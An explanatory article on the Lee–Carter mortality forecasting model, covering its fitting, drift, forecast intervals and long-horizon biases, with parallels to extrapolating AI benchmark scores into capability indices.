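# Lee–Carter mortality forecasting and the extrapolation of AI benchmark scores

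## Forecasting death rates and forecasting test scores

Mortality forecasters project death rates into the future, usually for every age at once. Their best-known method is the Lee–Carter model, which Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992. The model reduces a population's death rates to one number per year and extends that number along a trend. The trend is almost always linear, according to *Thirty years on* (Basellini, Camarda and Booth, 2023). Researchers who track artificial intelligence now do something similar with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI models, usually from 0 to 100%. They combine scores from dozens of benchmarks into one or a few capability numbers per model and extend the trend among the leading models.

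Both groups have to forecast many related series together. Extending each series on its own can work well over short periods. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a working paper from the US Social Security Administration, cites a 1997 test in which separate forecasts for each age beat a variety of joint methods in the short term. Over longer periods, though, trends that look reasonable separately can produce implausible forecasts together. Suppose 60-year-olds die at a rate of 10 per 1,000 a year and 70-year-olds at 20 per 1,000, and the first rate has been falling by 1% a year and the second by 2%. If both trends continue, the rates cross after about 68 years, and from then on the forecast gives 70-year-olds a better chance of surviving the year than 60-year-olds.

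Forecasting each age separately also misstates the uncertainty. A bad influenza winter raises death rates at many ages at once, so the forecast errors at those ages add up. A forecaster who treats the ages as independent assumes that those errors will partly cancel, and so gives too narrow a range for the total number of deaths.

Test scores raise the same difficulty. A straight line through the scores on one benchmark eventually passes 100%. If a forecaster extrapolates scores on an easy and a hard version of the same mathematics test separately, the forecasts may show future models scoring higher on the hard version. A shared index links such series, but the forecasts for two ages can still cross if their death rates fall at different speeds. Some demographers therefore ask for "age coherence", which *Forecasting mortality rates with a coherent ensemble averaging approach* explains as the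 requirement that long-term forecasts for different ages not diverge without limit.

Pension budgets depend on mortality forecasts. In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so pensions cost more than budgeted when people live longer than planners expected. *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method* (Girosi and King, 2007) reports that two technical panels advising US Social Security recommended the Lee–Carter model or a method consistent with it, and that the Census Bureau has used the model as a point of comparison for its population forecasts. Health and social planning also depends on population forecasts, which *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting* (Booth, Hyndman and colleagues, 2006) gives as a reason for the renewed interest in mortality forecasting.

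AI capability trends came into use more recently than mortality forecasts. The research group Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which gives each model a capability score. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version and used it in the system card (a capability and safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, discusses how laboratories might pace their own development. Kaplan considers the index alongside pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training.

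People outside AI labs also want to know how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists governments among the intended readers of its figures. The safety evaluator METR went inside the company to assess how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Public benchmark scores are a cruder record of progress, but anyone can check them.

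### The two tables

The mortality table has a row for each age and a column for each year. Each cell holds an age-specific death rate, which is the number of deaths at that age in that year divided by the person-years lived at that age. Someone alive for the whole year contributes one person-year, and someone who dies at the end of June contributes about half. The standard source is the Human Mortality Database, which covers only populations with virtually complete death registration and census data, so most of them are wealthy. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, one of its sponsors, has counted 41 countries or areas and 9 subpopulations in it.

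The United States series starts in 1933 and now runs through 2024, according to the Human Mortality Database's *What's New?* page. The table for each sex has 111 rows, one for each year of age from 0 to 109 and one for ages 110 and over, and 92 columns, one for each calendar year, for a total of 10,212 cells. Sex and country add two more dimensions, so the full data form a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions, indexed by sex, age, country and year. The data have flaws, such as exaggerated ages that distort the rates among the very old, but hardly any values are missing.

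The AI table, with benchmarks as rows and AI models as columns, is mostly empty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four in five of the table's 6,802 cells were empty, even after the researchers dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The gaps are systematic, because evaluators have little reason to run a strong new model on an old test where it would get nearly everything right, or a weak old model on research mathematics where it would score zero. The scores were also produced under different conditions. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself and took other results from outside sources, where the software around the model can differ from one entry to the next.

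The mortality table gains one column every year. The AI table gains a column whenever a company releases a model, which may happen several times in one month and perhaps not at all in the next, and many new models are weaker than those already on the market. Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability without using its release date. They then used the release dates to pick out the frontier, the models that were more capable at release than any earlier model. An AI forecaster therefore extends a series drawn from only some of the columns, while a demographer uses all of them.

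A single row of this table, which holds the scores on one benchmark, is a poor long-run record. As Epoch AI explains, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. The benchmark distinguishes models only while their scores are between these extremes, and models improve too fast for that to last long.

### Logs and logits

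Forecasters take the logarithm of death rates before looking for a pattern, because the rates tend to fall by proportions. A rate that halves each generation might go from 8 per 1,000 to 4, then 2, then 1, and the drops of 4, 2 and 1 look like a slowdown. The natural logarithms of these rates are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, which fall by about 0.69 each time. A falling straight line on the log scale is a constant percentage decline, and the rate can never drop below zero when converted back.

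Fitting the logarithms of death rates gives a 10% error at age 10 as much weight as a 10% error at age 80, although far more people die at 80. Lee and Carter partly corrected for this by later adjusting their index to reproduce the total number of deaths.

A test score has a ceiling as well as a floor, so the usual transformation is the logit, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a proportion. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 90% to 99%, which removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, adds 2.40. A straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped curve in scores, steep in the middle and flatter near the floor and ceiling.

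The stretching causes problems at both ends of the scale. The logit of 0 or 100% is infinite. Between 98% and 99%, the logit rises by 0.70, so a few faulty questions can look like a real difference in ability. Guessing also complicates the lower end, because a model that answers at random scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

### One pattern in a table

The next step is to find what the rows have in common. The numbers below are invented. Each cell is the log of a death rate minus the average log rate for that age over the three years, so a positive number means mortality was above that age's average.

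| | 1940 | 1980 | 2020 | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5 | 1.01 | 0.48 | −1.49 | 0.5 |
| Age 40 | 0.59 | 0.32 | −0.91 | 0.3 |
| Age 80 | 0.39 | 0.21 | −0.60 | 0.2 |
| **Index** | 2 | 1 | −3 | |

The product of the number at the end of a row and the number at the foot of a column is close to the entry in the cell where they meet. For age 5 in 1940, the product is 0.5 × 2 = 1.00, and the entry is 1.01. No product differs from its entry by more than 0.02. The index measures the general level of mortality, and the loadings measure how strongly each age responds when the index changes. In this small table, six numbers replace nine. In the US table, 111 loadings, 92 index values and 111 averages would replace 10,212 cells.

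Singular value decomposition finds these margins for any complete table. It splits the table into layers, each made by multiplying a list of numbers, one per row, by another list, one per column. The first layer comes as close to the table as a single layer can, measured by the sum of squared errors. The second does the same for what the first leaves over, and so on until nothing remains. Principal component analysis, in the form demographers use, is the same operation after subtracting each row's average. Statisticians call the patterns it finds components. The procedure is useful because the first two or three layers together give the best approximation possible with that many layers, as *Methods without Covariates* (2008), a book chapter on mortality forecasting, explains.

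The loadings and index values in the margins are not unique. Doubling every loading and halving every index value doesn't change their products, and neither does flipping the sign of every loading and every index value. Analysts therefore fix a convention. The table above uses Lee and Carter's, in which the loadings add up to 1 and the index values add up to 0.

The share of variation that a component captures is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared misses to the sum of the squared entries. For the invented table, this share is above 99.9%. It varies widely among real tables. For deaths from all causes among US men from 1950 to 2000, Girosi and King found that one component accounted for 93% of the variation, two for 97% and three for 99%. For lung cancer among Swedish men, one component accounted for only 38%. These figures measure how closely death rates at different ages moved together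 in the past, and a high share doesn't guarantee that the loadings will stay the same.

The same arithmetic works if the rows are benchmarks rather than ages, the columns are AI models, and the cells hold logits of scores. But ordinary singular value decomposition needs every cell filled, and four fifths of Ho and colleagues' table was empty. They instead used a least-squares search, adjusting the numbers for models and benchmarks until the predicted scores were close to the scores they had.

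### Extending the index and checking the forecast

Once the table has shrunk to an index, the forecaster has only that one series to extend. Demographers nearly always treat it as a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + e(t)

Here k(t) is the index in period t, d is the drift, or average step, and e(t) is a random shock with an average of zero. A shock shifts the whole future path because each step starts from the index's current value. The usual estimate of the drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps between them, so the values in between don't affect the estimate.

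In the invented table, the index goes from 2 to −3 in two 40-year steps, so the drift is −2.5 per step and the forecast for 2060 is −5.5. The loadings convert this number into a forecast for every age. At age 5, the log death rate falls by 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, which leaves the rate at about 29% of its 2020 level. The figure is about 47% at age 40 and 61% at age 80.

A forecast's horizon is how far it reaches beyond the last observation. If each shock has variance σ², the accumulated shocks h steps ahead have variance hσ². Their typical size therefore grows with the square root of the horizon, so forecasting four times as far ahead doubles it. The drift is also estimated, and with n steps of past data, the error in that estimate adds h²σ²/n to the forecast variance. This second term starts smaller but grows faster, and the two are equal when the horizon is as long as the historical record.

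Researchers backtest a forecasting method by setting aside the later data, forecasting them from the earlier data and measuring the error. Booth and colleagues, for example, fitted five methods to death rates up to 1985 for men and women in ten countries, then compared the forecasts for 1986–2000 with the actual rates. One measure of error is bias, the average of forecast minus actual. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so a method can have a small bias even when its errors are large. For men, the original Lee–Carter method had a bias of −0.11 in log death rates, so its forecasts were too low on average. The average size of its errors, ignoring their signs, was 0.31. The bias was smaller because some forecasts were too high and others too low, and much of the error cancelled.

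Long-range forecasts are hard to test. In the Social Security working paper's US backtest, the first forecast covered 1980 to 2002, and each later forecast started a year later with one more year of data. This gave 23 forecasts one year ahead but only one forecast 23 years ahead. Pension planners care most about the distant years, where there is the least evidence. AI forecasters look less far ahead, but their record is also short. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, to October 2028, and nobody can score that forecast yet.

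The 2060 forecast in the example depended on two assumptions: that the index would keep changing by its average step, and that each age would keep responding to it as before. Forecasters who extend a capability trend to predict future benchmark scores make the same assumptions about AI models. When does extending a few components give a good forecast of everything else?

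## How the Lee–Carter model fits and extends one mortality index

In *Modeling and Forecasting U.S. Mortality* (1992), Lee and Carter described a country's death rates with a single component. Their equation for the death rate m at age x in year t is

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + error

The term a(x) is the average log death rate at age x over all the years in the table. The mortality index k(t) falls as mortality improves, and the loading b(x) is how much the log death rate at age x falls when k(t) falls by 1. The error is the variation at a given age and year that the index doesn't explain.

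Only the index follows a trend, so the forecaster has to extend only that term. If it falls by the same amount every year, the death rate at each age falls by its own constant percentage. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* points out that the declines at any two ages stay in the same ratio whatever path the index takes. If the loading is 0.10 at one age and 0.05 at another, the log death rate at the first age always falls twice as fast.

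Lee and Carter estimated the averages and loadings from US death rates for 1933–1987, with men and women combined, in 19 age groups from infancy to 85 and over. In *The Lee-Carter Model*, computing notes for a Princeton course, Rodríguez repeated the calculation on a 2022 version of the data and got almost the same numbers. The averages correspond to about 26 deaths per 1,000 person-years in infancy, 0.5 at ages 10 to 14 and 198 at ages 85 and over. The loadings were 0.091 for infants, 0.112 at ages 1 to 4 and 0.050 at ages 15 to 19, so log death rates at ages 1 to 4 moved more than twice as much with the index as those at ages 15 to 19.

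### Fitting the averages, loadings and index

Ordinary regression can't fit this equation because nothing on its right-hand side is observed, and two of the unknowns, the loadings and the index, are multiplied together. Lee and Carter therefore set a(x) to the average log death rate at each age, subtracted it from that age's log rates, and applied singular value decomposition to the resulting matrix. The first component gives both the loadings and the index. Girosi and King note that this is the maximum likelihood fit if the errors are normally distributed with the same variance at every age.

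The decomposition doesn't settle the actual values of b(x) and k(t), because rescaling the loadings and the index in opposite directions leaves their products unchanged. A forecaster can also add any constant c to every index value and subtract b(x)c from every average:

[a(x) − b(x)c] + b(x)[k(t) + c] = a(x) + b(x)k(t)

Either change leaves every fitted death rate the same, so the data cannot distinguish between the versions. In statistical terms, the model is not identified. Lee and Carter make the solution unique by requiring the loadings b(x) to sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the index, and the index values k(t) to sum to 0, which fixes its zero point. The second constraint also makes b(x)k(t) average zero over the years, so a(x) equals the average log death rate at age x.

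The scale of the index depends only on the convention that the loadings sum to one. With 19 age groups the average loading is 1/19, or about 0.053, and with 111 single ages it would be about 0.009. The same fall in mortality would therefore change the index much more in the second case, so index values from studies with different age groups are not comparable.

Girosi and King prefer to make the squares of the loadings sum to 1, which does not change their forecasts. *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* (2014) proves that the choice of convention has no effect on the forecast if and only if shifting or rescaling the past index shifts or rescales its forecast in the same way. A random walk with drift meets this condition, but a method that pulls the index back toward zero does not, because the convention determines which point on the index is zero.

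### Matching the number of deaths

Singular value decomposition minimizes errors in the logarithms of death rates, so the fitted rates usually imply the wrong total number of deaths. Lee and Carter corrected this with a second estimate of the index. They kept a(x) and b(x) fixed and, for each year, searched for the k(t) that satisfies

D(t) = Σ N(x,t) exp[a(x) + b(x)k(t)]

where D(t) is the number of deaths that year, N(x,t) is the population at age x, and the sum runs over all ages. If every loading is positive, the right-hand side rises steadily with k, so at most one value can fit. If some loadings are negative there may be several, and Girosi and King warn that the solution is not always unique.

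This step needs only a year's total deaths and its population by age, so a researcher can calculate the index for years that have no reliable death rates by age. Lee and Carter's forecast used an index from 1900 to 1989, a much longer period than the one they used to estimate the loadings.

Later researchers changed this step more than any other. Lee and Miller matched life expectancy instead of deaths, which removes the need for population counts. Booth, Maindonald and Smith matched the distribution of deaths across ages. Wilmoth proposed estimating all the parameters at once by least squares, weighted by the number of deaths at each age. Some researchers use the index from the decomposition without adjusting it.

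### The drift depends on two observations

Lee and Carter tried several standard time series models on the index and found that a random walk with drift suited their data best, but they said other data might need a different model. Booth and colleagues cite two findings in favor of the random walk: the index fell at a constant rate in the G7 countries, and where a more complex model fitted better, its forecasts were only marginally different.

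Suppose the index has values k(0), k(1), and so on up to k(n), which makes n steps. The natural estimate of the drift is the average step:

d̂ = {[k(1) − k(0)] + [k(2) − k(1)] + … + [k(n) − k(n−1)]} / n

Every value except the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as Nau (2014) explains in *Notes on the random walk model*. They cancel, which leaves

d̂ = [k(n) − k(0)] / n

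The forecast extends the straight line through the first and last points of the index. An unusually bad year in the middle of the record raises one yearly change and lowers the next by the same amount, so it does not affect the drift.

If the index is a random walk with drift, each step is the drift plus an independent shock. The average step, which depends only on the first and last values, is then the maximum likelihood estimate of the drift, so ignoring the years in between loses no information about it. Those years do help to estimate the size of the shocks, as well as the averages and loadings. The 1918 influenza epidemic lay well inside Lee and Carter's record, so it could not affect their drift estimate, but the jump in mortality and the recovery would have made ordinary shocks look larger than they were. Lee and Carter added a separate term to the model to account for the epidemic.

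If the trend has changed direction, or if the first or last year was abnormal, the same formula can produce a badly wrong forecast. Girosi and King give the example of deaths of Portuguese men in transport accidents, where the forecast ignores every year between the first and last. A regression line would use every year, but it passes through the center of the data, so its forecast can start some way from the latest observation, while a random walk always starts from that observation.

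### How the forecast variance grows

The forecast of the index h steps ahead is k(n) + h·d̂. The value that eventually occurs is

k(n + h) = k(n) + h·d + e(n+1) + e(n+2) + … + e(n+h)

If the forecaster knew the true drift d, the only error would be the sum of the h future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add, so the error would have variance hσ², where σ² is the variance of one shock.

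In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift from the past, and past shocks affect the estimate. The index moved from k(0) to k(n) through n steps of drift and n shocks, so

d̂ = d + (average of the n past shocks)

The variance of that average is σ²/n. The forecast uses the estimated drift h times over, which multiplies the error by h and its variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

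forecast variance = hσ² + h²σ²/n = hσ²(1 + h/n)

Uncertainty about the drift therefore widens the interval by a factor of √(1 + h/n). The factor is 1.10 when the horizon is a fifth of the record's length and 1.41 when the two are equal. Lecture slides in the University of New Mexico's *The forecasters' toolbox* give the same formula with the number of observations instead of steps, which makes little difference unless the record is short.

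Even the longer formula omits some errors. The Social Security working paper lists two, which arise because the loadings are estimates and the model discards every component after the first. The forecaster may also have chosen the wrong time series model, or the future may not resemble the past. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that, in a test of another family of time series models, intervals that should have contained 95% of later values contained only 71% to 87%. Some demographers have called Lee–Carter intervals implausibly narrow for similar reasons.

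Girosi and King combine the model's two equations into one and find that it also allows only two kinds of shock. A shock either affects a single age independently of the others or moves every age at once, in proportion to the loadings. The shared shocks are therefore largest at the ages where mortality has fallen fastest. A harsh winter that killed many people over 70 but few others would fit neither kind.

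### A worked example

The death rates below are invented. They are deaths per 100,000 person-years at three ages over five years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 10 | 50 | 48 | 47 | 44 | 43 |
| Age 40 | 200 | 196 | 193 | 186 | 183 |
| Age 70 | 2,000 | 1,970 | 1,955 | 1,905 | 1,885 |

The natural logs of the rates at age 10 are 3.912, 3.871, 3.850, 3.784 and 3.761. Their average, a(x), is 3.836. The averages for ages 40 and 70 are 5.255 and 7.572. Subtracting each average from its row gives the upper part of the next table.

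| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 10 | 0.076 | 0.035 | 0.014 | −0.052 | −0.075 | 0.505 |
| Age 40 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.008 | −0.029 | −0.045 | 0.298 |
| Age 70 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.020 | −0.030 | 0.197 |
| **Index, first estimate** | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.028 | −0.101 | −0.149 | |
| **Index, matched to deaths** | 0.148 | 0.072 | 0.031 | −0.099 | −0.152 | |

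Software for singular value decomposition normally returns loadings whose squares sum to 1. Here those loadings are 0.816, 0.481 and 0.319, which add up to 1.617. Dividing each loading by 1.617 and multiplying each index value by 1.617 gives the values in the table, where the loadings sum to 1.

Suppose that 100,000 people live at each age in every year. In Year 5 there were 43 + 183 + 1,885 = 2,111 deaths, but the fitted rates imply about 2,112. Lowering the index from −0.149 to −0.152 makes the fitted total match the actual deaths. In Year 3 the fitted rates imply slightly too few deaths, so the index rises from 0.028 to 0.031.

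The matched index falls by 0.300 in four steps, from 0.148 to −0.152, so the drift is −0.0749 per year before rounding. The 20-year forecast is

k(25) = −0.152 + 20 × (−0.0749) = −1.650

The last step is to rebuild the death rates. At age 10 the forecast log rate is 3.836 + 0.505 × (−1.650) = 3.003, which converts to 20 deaths per 100,000.

To calculate the forecast interval, the forecaster needs the size of a typical shock. The four steps were −0.076, −0.040, −0.130 and −0.053, so their standard deviation is about 0.040. If the drift is known, the standard deviation of the forecast index after 20 years is 0.040 × √20, or 0.18. If the drift is estimated from the four steps, it is 0.040 × √(20 + 400/4), or about 0.43. The intervals in the table extend 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the forecast.

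| | Year 5 | Year 25 forecast | 95% interval, drift known | 95% interval, drift estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 10 | 43 | 20 | 17–24 | 13–31 |
| Age 40 | 183 | 117 | 106–130 | 91–151 |
| Age 70 | 1,885 | 1,402 | 1,309–1,502 | 1,185–1,659 |

Even the intervals in the last column are too narrow. The multiplier 1.96 would be right if the forecaster knew the size of the shocks, but the forecaster has to estimate it from only four steps. The usual correction, which Nau describes, raises the multiplier to 3.18 here and widens the interval at age 10 to about 10–40.

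Five years is far too short a record for a 20-year forecast, because the endpoint formula magnifies any shock in the final year. Suppose a bad winter, an ordinary shock, had left the Year 5 index 0.04 higher. The forecast would start 0.04 higher and fall by 0.01 less in each of the next 20 years, so it would end 0.24 higher. In general, a final-year shock changes the forecast by 1 + h/n times its own size, where h is the number of years forecast and n is the number of yearly changes in the record. Here h is 20 and n is 4, so the multiple is six. With the same loadings, a shock of that size in Year 3 would leave the central forecast unchanged.

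### The US forecast

Lee and Carter's data covered 89 annual steps, from 1900 to 1989. The index had a drift of −0.365 a year and a shock standard deviation of 0.652, and it stood at −11.05 in 1989. Extending the drift for 61 years gives −33.3 in 2050. Rodríguez gives a 95% interval of −43.3 to −23.3, which leaves out uncertainty about the drift. Including it, using the formula above with n = 89, widens the interval by a factor of 1.30, to between −46.3 and −20.4.

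The drift lowers death rates by 4.0% a year at ages 1 to 4 and by 1.8% a year at ages 15 to 19. By 2050 the rate for the younger group would be about 8% of its 1989 level, with an interval from 3% to 25% if the drift is known. The rate for the older group would be about 33% of its 1989 level, with an interval from 20% to 54%. The younger group's interval is proportionally wider because its loading is larger.

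A full set of death rates gives life expectancy at birth. Lee and Carter forecast that it would reach 86.05 years in 2065, a gain of 10.5 years. Their forecasts were substantially higher than those of the Social Security Administration's Office of the Actuary. Their interval for 2065, which allowed for uncertainty about the trend, ran from 5.6 years below the forecast to 3.9 years above it.

The interval is lopsided because equal changes in the index don't produce equal changes in life expectancy. Once few children and young adults die, further percentage reductions in their death rates save few years of life. Life expectancy therefore rose more and more slowly over the century, while the index fell at a roughly constant rate with shocks of roughly constant size. This made the index much easier to extend than life expectancy.

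Lee and Carter also checked whether the forecast depended on the length of the record. Shortening it from 90 years to 30 made little difference. Records of 10 or 20 years gave less stable results, as expected from the factor 1 + h/n.

### Why the method became standard

For Lee and Carter's 19 age groups and 55 years, the model replaces 1,045 death rates with 19 averages, 19 loadings and 55 index values. The forecast needs only two more numbers, the drift and the size of a typical shock. A single index often fits death rates from all causes well. Girosi and King found that the first component accounted for at least 90% of the variation in men's death rates in 15 of 24 countries. The exceptions included Denmark, at 70%, and Iceland, at 57%.

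The Lee–Carter model also leaves little to the forecaster's opinion. Academics criticized many official forecasts for relying on expert judgment about future improvement and giving a single path without probabilities. With Lee and Carter's method, two people who apply the same steps to the same data get the same forecast, and the shocks in the model give an interval around it. *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy in 27 countries* (2023) attributes the model's popularity to its limited use of judgment, its easily interpreted parameters, and the share of past variation it captures. That study used the model to estimate what life expectancy in 2020 would have been without the pandemic.

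The forecaster still has to choose the first year of the record, which is one of the two points that determine the drift, and whether to start the forecast from the last fitted death rates or the last actual ones.

Girosi and King list Japan's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research among the users of Lee–Carter, with a 2002 forecast. The method's official role in the United States was more limited. It served as a point of comparison, and advisers recommended it. *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data* (2018) reports that many statistical offices now forecast mortality by extrapolation and describes Lee–Carter as the most used method of that kind. In insurance research, *Estimating the term structure of mortality* (Hári, De Waegenaere and colleagues, 2008) calls it the benchmark.

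Many of these uses go well beyond the US data for which Lee and Carter designed the model. For example, researchers have applied it to single causes of death, although Lee and Carter thought it should not be used routinely for that. Girosi and King found that for homicide among men, the first component accounted for less than half of the variation in most of the 24 countries, so a forecast based on it would leave out most of the past variation in those countries' death rates.

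## Why Lee–Carter forecasts go wrong over long horizons

In most backtests of the Lee–Carter model, people lived longer than it forecast. *Evaluating the performance of the Lee-Carter method for forecasting mortality* (Lee and Miller, 2001) tested the model on US data from 1900 to 1998, with forecasts that started as early as 1921. According to the summary in the Social Security working paper *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates*, the forecasts of life expectancy tended to be too low, although the official Social Security projections were further off. The spread of the errors was about what the model implied up to ten years ahead, but it matched less well at longer horizons. Smaller tests on Japan, Canada, France and Sweden gave similar results.

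Booth and colleagues compared the original model with four later versions. The Lee–Miller version uses data from 1950 onward and starts the forecast from observed death rates. The Booth–Maindonald–Smith version uses a starting year after which the index is close to a straight line. The Hyndman–Ullah version smooths death rates across ages and uses six components. The De Jong–Tickle version keeps one index but makes the loadings vary smoothly with age. The table gives the average errors (forecast minus actual) across ten countries for 1986–2000.

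| Method | Record starts | Log death rates, men | Log death rates, women | Life expectancy, men (years) | Life expectancy, women (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 1900 or 1921 | −0.11 | −0.38 | −0.77 | +0.28 |
| Lee–Miller | 1950 | +0.06 | −0.02 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Booth–Maindonald–Smith | 1962–1976 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.62 | +0.15 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 1950 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.68 | +0.12 |
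| De Jong–Tickle | 1950 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.96 | +0.05 |

The five methods underestimated men's life expectancy in 47 of the 50 combinations of method and country. For women, no method had a statistically significant bias. The four later versions forecast log death rates much better than the original Lee–Carter method, but the five methods did not differ significantly in accuracy for life expectancy.

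The Social Security working paper covered 16 countries, with men and women combined, and made its first forecasts from 1980. In 14 of the countries, between 70% and 99% of the life expectancy forecasts were too low. In the other two, Japan and the United States, the forecasts were usually too high. At horizons of 16 years or more, every forecast was too low in most countries. These percentages are weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because each country's 276 or more forecasts overlap. If mortality fell unusually fast in the 1990s, that alone would make dozens of them too low.

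Bergeron-Boucher and Kjærgaard (2022), in *Mortality forecasting at age 65 and above*, made 806 forecasts with different fitting periods and horizons. They trace the model's usual underprediction to the assumption that each age always responds to the index in the same way. This assumption did not suit every population or age, but they conclude that the model is "not fundamentally biased".

### Improvement moved from young ages to old

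In the first half of the twentieth century, death rates fell fastest among infants and children. In several industrialized countries, that decline has since slowed, while the decline among the elderly has sped up. Chen, Shi and Shu (2023), in *Managing Mortality and Aging Risks with a Time-Varying Lee–Carter Model*, estimated the loadings in successive 30-year windows, using average death rates in 15 countries from 1950 to 2019. The profile of loadings became flatter as those at younger ages shrank and those at older ages grew, a shift demographers call rotation.

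A model with fixed loadings keeps assigning most of the improvement to the young. An invented population with only two dangerous ages shows the effect on life expectancy. One percent of babies die at birth. Everyone else reaches 70, when 40% die, and the survivors all die at 90. Life expectancy is therefore

0.99 × (70 + 0.60 × 20) = 81.18 years

Suppose the index has been falling by 0.05 a year, with a loading of 0.8 at birth and 0.2 at age 70. The log risk has been falling by 0.04 a year at birth and 0.01 at age 70, and the forecaster extends these trends for 25 years. The index keeps falling at the same speed over that period, but the loadings change to 0.6 at birth and 0.4 at age 70.

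| | Today | Forecast for year 25 | Actual in year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading at birth | | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Loading at age 70 | | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Risk of death at birth | 1.00% | 0.37% | 0.47% |
| Risk of death at age 70 | 40.0% | 31.2% | 24.3% |
| Life expectancy | 81.18 | 83.46 | 84.75 |

The forecast life expectancy is about 1.3 years too low, even though the forecaster predicted the index perfectly. The forecast underestimates deaths among babies by only one in 1,000, which adds about 0.09 years to life expectancy. It also overestimates deaths at age 70 by about seven in every 100 people, each of whom loses 20 years, and this subtracts about 1.37 years.

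In this example, the forecast log death rate is 0.25 too low at birth and 0.25 too high at 70, and the average error is zero. A forecaster who checked only that average would see no bias. The original model's results for men in the table from Booth and colleagues have a similar explanation. Its forecast death rates were far too low at young ages, where few people die, and slightly too high at older ages, where most deaths occur. As a result, the model underestimated log death rates on average but still underestimated life expectancy.

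The Social Security working paper found the same pattern. In most countries, more than three quarters of its forecasts of deaths at ages 65 and over were too high. It also tested a rival model that forecasts each age group's yearly improvement separately, with each forecast soon settling near that group's past average. That model's life expectancy forecasts were too low about as often as Lee–Carter's, so the bias doesn't come from using a single index. Any method that extends each age's past rate of improvement will underestimate life expectancy if improvement later shifts to the ages where most people die.

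If improvement at old ages slows down instead, the error is in the opposite direction. This happened in the United States, where the forecasts underestimated deaths at the oldest ages and overestimated life expectancy.

### Gaps between ages grow without limit

Fixed loadings also distort the age pattern of mortality. The single equation that Girosi and King derived from the model is a random walk with drift for every age at once:

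log m(x,t) = log m(x,t−1) + b(x)d + [b(x)e(t) + ε(x,t) − ε(x,t−1)]

where ε(x,t) is the model's error term. Each age drifts by its own constant amount, b(x)d, and the brackets hold the two kinds of shock that the model allows. An ordinary random walk with drift has the same form but lets the shocks at any pair of ages have any correlation, so Lee–Carter is a special case of it.

A forecaster using the ordinary model draws a straight line through the first and last observed log death rates at each age. Girosi and King prove that the slope of this line equals the true drift on average, whether the data come from the ordinary model or from Lee–Carter. The Lee–Carter estimate makes better use of the data when its assumptions about shocks are true, but is generally biased when they are false.

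The bias arises because the first component follows the direction in which death rates vary most, and large shocks can shift that direction away from the trend. Suppose death rates at two ages both fall by 2% a year, with independent yearly shocks of about 1% at the first age and 5% at the second. If the forecaster estimates the loadings from yearly changes, as Girosi and King do to simplify their proof, the component gives most of the weight to the second age. The forecast declines are then about 0.4% a year at the first age and 2.3% at the second.

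Forecasters normally estimate the loadings from the levels of the log rates, where a trend builds up faster than random shocks do. With 50 years of data, the same example gives declines of about 1.9% and 2.1%, close to the true values. Girosi and King's illustration has shocks 20 times as large at one age as at the other, a ratio they say they chose to make the effect visible. This bias is probably minor for all-cause mortality with a long record.

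Their other result matters more for long forecasts, and it applies to both models. Take two ages, x and y, and let gap(h) be the difference between their forecast log death rates h years ahead. Both rates follow straight lines, so

gap(h) = gap(0) + h·d·[b(x) − b(y)]

The forecast gap between two age groups' log death rates changes by the same amount every year indefinitely, unless their loadings are equal. With the loadings and drift of Lee and Carter's US forecast, the gap between ages 1 to 4 and ages 15 to 19 widens by about 0.023 a year, so the ratio of the older group's death rate to the younger group's doubles about every 31 years. Over two centuries, the ratio would rise more than ninetyfold.

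Girosi and King measure how jagged an age profile is by averaging the squared gaps in log mortality between neighboring ages. Each gap changes linearly with the forecast horizon h, so its square is a parabola that opens upward, and so is the average. The profile may get smoother at first, as lines that started far apart converge, but past the parabola's lowest point it gets more jagged every year, unless all the loadings are equal.

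The same argument applies to any measure that sums squared differences of this kind, including the distance from a fixed baseline such as a standard life table. It also applies backward in time, so if a forecaster fits the model to 1950–2000 and extends it back to 1900, the profile again becomes more jagged after a point. The model would therefore produce this pattern even if real age profiles were becoming smoother.

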